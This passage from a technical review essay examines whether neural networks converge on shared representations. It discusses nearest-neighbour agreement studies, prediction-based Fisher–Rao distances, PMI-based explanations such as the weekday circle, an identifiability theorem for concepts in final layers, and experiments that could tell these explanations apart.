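Even that score may measure only broad categories. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be some other car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was instead set to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the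 collection grew.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues regard the neighbour agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction as agreement on coarse categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so scale alone may not explain why only local agreement survived.

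The trend for more capable models to have more similar representations has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones did not follow it on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but partly followed it on two tests closer to next-token prediction.

Language models' representations are much more similar to one another than to those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and compared how each model ranked the distances between captions. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the models share fine structure in how they represent text, but they all received the same captions, so a random-weights baseline would be needed to measure how much of the similarity comes from training.

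### Comparing predictions instead of activations

Distances between activations have a further problem, since rewriting a model's weights can change them without changing any prediction. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint, avoids this by measuring the distance between two contexts from the probabilities a model gives to the next token. If these are p and q, the Fisher–Rao distance between them is, up to scale,

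d(p, q) = 2 arccos(sum of √(p(y)q(y)) over all tokens y).

The distance between two contexts is zero if a model makes the same next-token predictions for both, and greatest if the two contexts have no possible next token in common. Two models agree if their distances rank the pairs of contexts in the same order, even if the models have different vocabularies.

Picozzi compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of network. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions, 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations, and 0.61 for distances between last-layer activations. Controlling for spelling, or for the best predictor based on short word sequences, left at least 98% of the agreement between predictions.

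The 0.88 figure is evidence that models learn similar relations between contexts, but it does not show that they represent those relations the same way. If two models make the same predictions, the distances between those predictions must also match, whatever happens inside the models. The 0.62 figure is more relevant to internal representations, but it is hard to interpret because it depends on each model's coordinates. It is also far below Koepke and colleagues' figures for captions, which came from other models and texts, so the choice of test evidently matters a lot.

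Picozzi also tested whether a linear probe trained on one model would work on others. The probe sorted contexts into eight semantic categories with 72% accuracy on the model it was trained on and 66% on others, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is more direct evidence for claims about concepts than a similarity score, because the same named categories could be read from more than one model.

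### Agreement with people

Models could learn representations that are similar to one another's but different from people's. Two possible examples are the "mine" and "yours" labels for Othello discs and the sparse-autoencoder direction that Nanda found with several seeds but could not interpret.

According to Huh and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colour words in language models resembled the differences people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues obtained a similar arrangement from how often colours occur near one another in photographs. Colour is a favourable case, however, because people's similarity judgements give a clear standard for comparison.

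Picozzi compared models with people on a broader task, predicting how a sentence continues. On 512 sentence openings, the average squared distance between the meanings of the models' continuations and people's was about 0.34 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 2.8 billion, so a fortyfold increase in size reduced it by only about 12%. Across the six sizes tested, the relations among the sentences in the models correlated with those in people at about 0.82 to 0.85, after correction for unreliable measurements.

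These comparisons measure how similarly models and people continue a text. Language models train on text that people wrote, so some resemblance is expected even if the models use quite different concepts. The remaining differences in their continuations also don't show which concepts differ.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that measures based on covariance cannot solve the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. For example, if nearly every text about France is in French, many models might share a direction that responds to both properties. We cannot tell from its correlation with other models' directions whether it represents *in France*, *in French* or *either of these*.

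### More tasks, larger models and simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied data should leave fewer options. A larger model can compute more functions, so it is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

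More tasks could rule out a representation that confuses two concepts. But no additional task can distinguish (F, L) from (F + L, L) if later layers can always compensate, and a larger network can easily do so. The bias towards simplicity therefore has to be the main explanation for why networks would learn similar coordinates, but it cannot remove every ambiguity. Weight decay, a common way of favouring simple solutions, penalises the sum of the squared weights, and rotating the activations leaves that sum unchanged.

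They also describe an idealised world in which a training objective does determine the representation almost completely. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two observations a and b is

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the probability that they occur near each other. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A contrastive learner trains to distinguish pairs that occurred together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such a learner can reach its best possible performance with a representation that satisfies

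f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant.

If photographs and sentences perfectly record the same events, replacing each photograph with its sentence leaves all these probabilities unchanged. The image model's representations must then have the same dot products as the language model's, so if both have the same number of dimensions, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection. This is a much closer match than agreement up to a linear map.

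The assumptions are just as strong. Every event must have exactly one photograph and one sentence, and each must identify the event completely. A real caption omits most of what is in the picture, and a photograph can't show a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely models trained on them can agree. As expected, they found better agreement with more detailed captions. Koepke and colleagues found that the improvement stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between models of the same type.

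The argument also concerns contrastive learners. A language model's training objective constrains the dot product between a context and a possible next token, not between two contexts.

### How word statistics can produce a circle

Two models of text might agree because they learn the same word statistics, so the PMI argument can explain their agreement without a shared model of reality. Picozzi cites recent work that traces the geometry of representations to symmetries in those statistics. The days of the week illustrate how this could happen.

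Suppose the PMI of two days of the week depends only on how far apart they are: 2 for a day with itself, 1 for neighbouring days, 0 for days two apart and −1 for days three apart. Shifting every day by one leaves these values unchanged, and this symmetry determines the best low-dimensional representation.

The 7 × 7 table of these numbers is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of every such matrix are waves around the week. If κ_r is the PMI of days r apart, the wave that completes m cycles in a week has the eigenvalue

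λ_m = κ₀ + 2κ₁cos(2πm/7) + 2κ₂cos(4πm/7) + 2κ₃cos(6πm/7).

For one, two and three cycles, the eigenvalues are about 5.05, 0.31 and 0.64. Each occurs twice, once for a sine and once for a cosine. The constant eigenvector, which does not distinguish the days, has an eigenvalue of 2. The best two-dimensional summary of the differences between days therefore gives day k the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

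which place the seven days in order around a circle. This plane accounts for about 84% of the total for all the waves.

Any two models that learned these dot products would have the same circle, even if neither had a concept of time beyond the word statistics. This explanation also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that positions between two days do not represent times between them, because the statistics determine only seven points. The same reasoning applies to a sequence with two ends, such as a list of years. The strongest pattern then usually rises from one end to the other, and the second strongest separates the middle from both ends. Together they form a curve much like the (t, t²) example.

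The resulting geometry matches a human concept here because people write about the days of the week in a way that reflects their order. Word statistics alone do not explain the match. Where writing habits don't follow a concept people recognise, the same process would give models a shared structure that nobody could name.

### Concepts as hidden causes of text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect next-token prediction to concepts more directly. They suppose that a list of discrete hidden variables c, such as *in France* and *in French*, generates both the context x and the next token y. Once c is known, the context gives no further information about the next token. They claim that the final layer of a model with perfect predictions is then approximately

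f(x) = A[log p(c given x)] + b,

where the bracket contains one entry for every possible combination of concepts.

A special case shows why log-probabilities might appear. Suppose the only concept is whether the text is in French, and let P be its probability given the context. If "chien" occurs only in French and "dog" only in English, then

log [p(chien given x) / p(dog given x)] = log [P/(1 − P)] + constant.

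The left side is a difference between two token scores, which is linear in f(x). A linear readout of the final layer must therefore give the log-odds that the text is in French.

The general derivation begins with Bayes' rule. For any combination c that the context and token allow,

p(y given x) = p(c given x) p(y given c) / p(c given x, y).

Taking logarithms and averaging over c, with the weights p(c given y), gives

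log p(y given x) = Σ p(c given y) log p(c given x) + b_y − h_y(x),

where b_y does not depend on the context and h_y(x) is the average of log p(c given x, y). Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes the softmax denominator. With enough tokens, one can solve the resulting equations for f(x), as in the proof of linear identifiability. This gives

f(x) = A[log p(c given x)] + b − (Dᵀ)⁻¹h(x),

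where h(x) lists the differences h_y(x) − h_y₀(x) and D contains the differences between unembeddings. The claimed result follows if the last term is negligible. Liu and colleagues assume that the context and next token together almost determine c, with a probability of error ε that tends to zero. They add three conditions on the tokens used in the proof:

- Diversity: the differences between unembeddings make D invertible.
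- Total variation: p(c given y) and p(c given y₀) are so similar that the total variation distance between them shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|.
- Coverage: log p(c given x, y) and log p(c given x, y₀) differ by at most δ for every c, and δ tends to zero.

The coverage condition is much more restrictive than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the difference it limits equals

log [p(y given c) / p(y₀ given c)] − log [p(y given x) / p(y₀ given x)].

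Only the second term depends on the context. If the whole expression stays within δ of zero for every c and every context, the second term can vary by at most 2δ between contexts. This term is the difference in token scores that the theorem is meant to explain, so the theorem allows an error of up to δ in a quantity that varies by at most 2δ. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying only to combinations of concepts relevant to the context, but their proof sums over all combinations.

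The "chien" and "dog" example violates both the coverage and the total variation conditions, yet its linear relation is exact because each word alone determines the only concept. The theorem therefore gives a plausible form for the final layer, but its conditions do not convincingly explain why real models would have that form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation condition is hard to verify and that a more general one might replace it.

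The derivation also doesn't require the hidden variables to be human concepts. They must include everything in the context that affects the next token, such as an unusual name that is about to recur. The same equation would apply if variables that nobody could name generated the text.

### Twenty concepts and a single one

Twenty binary concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the final layer has 4,096 dimensions, A has 4,096 rows and more than a million columns, so it can't be inverted. Without further restrictions, very different probabilities for the combinations could produce the same activation.

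Individual concepts may still be readable. If the 20 concepts are independent given the context, the logarithm of each joint probability is a sum of 20 logarithms, one for each concept. The activation then depends on 40 numbers, two for each concept, instead of a million. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for 40 numbers.

Liu and colleagues use this idea to derive two corollaries about contexts that differ in only one binary concept, such as the same sentence about a king and about a queen. First, the differences between the paired contexts' embeddings should be parallel across all pairs that differ in that concept, and the size of each difference should depend on how certain the context makes the concept. Second, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier applied to the embeddings, should be able to tell the two contexts apart.

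To justify treating the concepts as independent, they assume that each context makes one combination of concepts almost certain, but this isn't quite enough. Suppose a text has a 99% chance of being in French and about France, and a 1% chance of being neither. Treating the two concepts as independent gives "neither" a probability of 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Such errors have little effect on average probabilities, but the theorem uses logarithms of probabilities, where a hundredfold error matters even for an unlikely combination.

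Even if the corollaries hold, they support only the claim that a concept is readable, because they compare contexts in which all other concepts stay fixed. The variable 2F + L also distinguishes every pair of contexts that differ only in F, but it mixes the place (F) with the language (L).

Liu and colleagues tested the corollaries on 27 contrasts between words, such as singular and plural, male and female, and English and French. For each contrast, they calculated the difference between the words' representations and trained a linear classifier. They scaled the differences and the classifiers' weights to the same length, then took the dot product of every difference with every classifier's weights. In Pythia and Llama-2 models, the result was close to an identity matrix, so each classifier matched its own contrast and few of the others. They report similar results for Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

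This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. A classifier trained on pairs of words will tend to point along the difference between them, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The match also can't be exact, because the contrasts include "add" to "adds", "add" to "adding" and "adding" to "adds". If these changes are linear, the third is the first minus the second, so the 27 directions are not independent.

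They also trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the final layers of Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched each classifier's estimate of a concept's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types. This theory doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers have found most of the clearest linear representations.

### Gradient descent and partial recovery

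A training objective may allow several solutions, and the training procedure favours one of them. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, in which prediction makes the model match the log-odds of concepts and gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. According to Liu and colleagues, this theory requires an invertible relationship between concepts and text and covers only the final layer.

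A simplified case shows how the two ideas can work together. Suppose the log-odds of "king" against "queen" equal those of "actor" against "actress" in every context. Then the dot product of the context's embedding, f(x), with the difference between the two words' unembeddings must be the same for both pairs. If the third coordinate of f(x) is zero in every context, the differences could be (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −3), which give the same log-odds but are not parallel.

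Gradient descent would not create this mismatch. Each step changes an unembedding by a weighted sum of context embeddings, whose third coordinates are all zero. If the embeddings are fixed and the unembeddings start at zero, the third coordinate stays at zero and both differences become (1, 2, 0). In real training, the embeddings move and the unembeddings start at random values, so gradient descent only tends to avoid the mismatch. This tendency could still help explain why researchers find parallel differences that the predictions alone do not require.

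Models might also agree about some concepts and not others. One possible reason is that recovering a few chosen concepts takes far fewer data sets than recovering every factor behind the data, as Rajendran and colleagues proved.

The saving comes from identifying only the chosen concepts and leaving unrelated directions undetermined. If a data set favours examples in which a concept a has a value near b, with Gaussian noise, the log-odds that an example z came from this set rather than the general one are a quadratic function of a·z. Every model that fits the data must reproduce these quadratics. Comparing them across data sets determines the concept directions, up to scale and shift, provided that for any two concepts some data set selects for one without the other.

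If language models learn in a similar way, separately trained models should agree on concepts that vary independently across many kinds of text and differ more in other respects. Rajendran and colleagues argue that the training data of large models are diverse enough for this, but they do not test it. Their experiments on recovering concepts used artificial data with at most four concepts. In their experiment on Llama, they assumed the model already represented truth linearly and used this to steer it towards truthful answers. Its accuracy on a test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, but it became worse at predicting text.

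### Correct outputs from fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that gradient training may produce poorly organised representations even when the outputs are correct. The paper calls them fractured because they split one concept into unconnected pieces, and entangled because they mix concepts that should be separate.

Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by computing the brightness or colour at every position. Some of these networks evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose the pictures they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. In the network trained to draw the same skull, similar changes distort the picture in ways that do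 not correspond to its parts.

This shows that correct outputs do not guarantee orderly internals, but a single picture places few constraints on a network. A network that never has to draw the skull with its mouth open gains nothing from representing the mouth separately. On Huh and colleagues' account, solutions should vary most when there are so few constraints. A language model faces many more constraints, because it must predict texts in which the same concepts appear in many different combinations. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that training a small network on several logic gates left fewer possible explanations of it.

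That reply is incomplete because diverse data may force a model to represent common concepts in an orderly way but still leave rare ones fractured, and good average performance would not reveal the difference. The comparison with evolved networks also does not show that gradient descent itself caused the disorder, since the evolved networks differed in history as well as training method. People had selected their ancestors through a long series of other pictures.

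### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Agreement between ordinary language models cannot show which explanation is right, because such models usually have similar training data, a similar design and the same kind of optimiser. Experiments would need to vary these separately.

Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of artificial languages with the same word frequencies but different rules for which words follow which. When the models predicted equally well, changing the language changed the distances between their predictions almost exactly as expected, while changing the architecture made hardly any difference. This result was close to inevitable because those distances come from the predictions themselves. Repeating the comparison with middle-layer activations would be a real test. If word statistics explain the geometry, the distances between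 activations should also depend mainly on the language.

One could test the role of gradient descent by keeping the language and the quality of the predictions fixed while changing the optimiser, the initial weights or the penalty on large weights. Linear identifiability already limits how much the final layers could differ, so it would be more informative to compare hidden layers, or angles, which a linear map need not preserve. If these changed with the optimiser, the data alone could not explain why models learn similar representations.

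A sharper test would be to alter a corpus so that Monday appears near Thursday as often as it now appears near Tuesday, while keeping explicit statements about the order of the week. The days should move if co-occurrence produces the weekday circle, but stay in order if the circle comes from learning what the text says about time.

The best evidence for the fractured-representation hypothesis would come from editing the same concept in several models that predict equally well. If a model has a unified concept of a city's location, editing it to place the city in France should change the model's answers about the city's language, currency and national capital together, in rare contexts as well as common ones. If the edit worked for only some of these facts, and the failures differed from model to model, the models would have similar outputs without a shared, unified concept.
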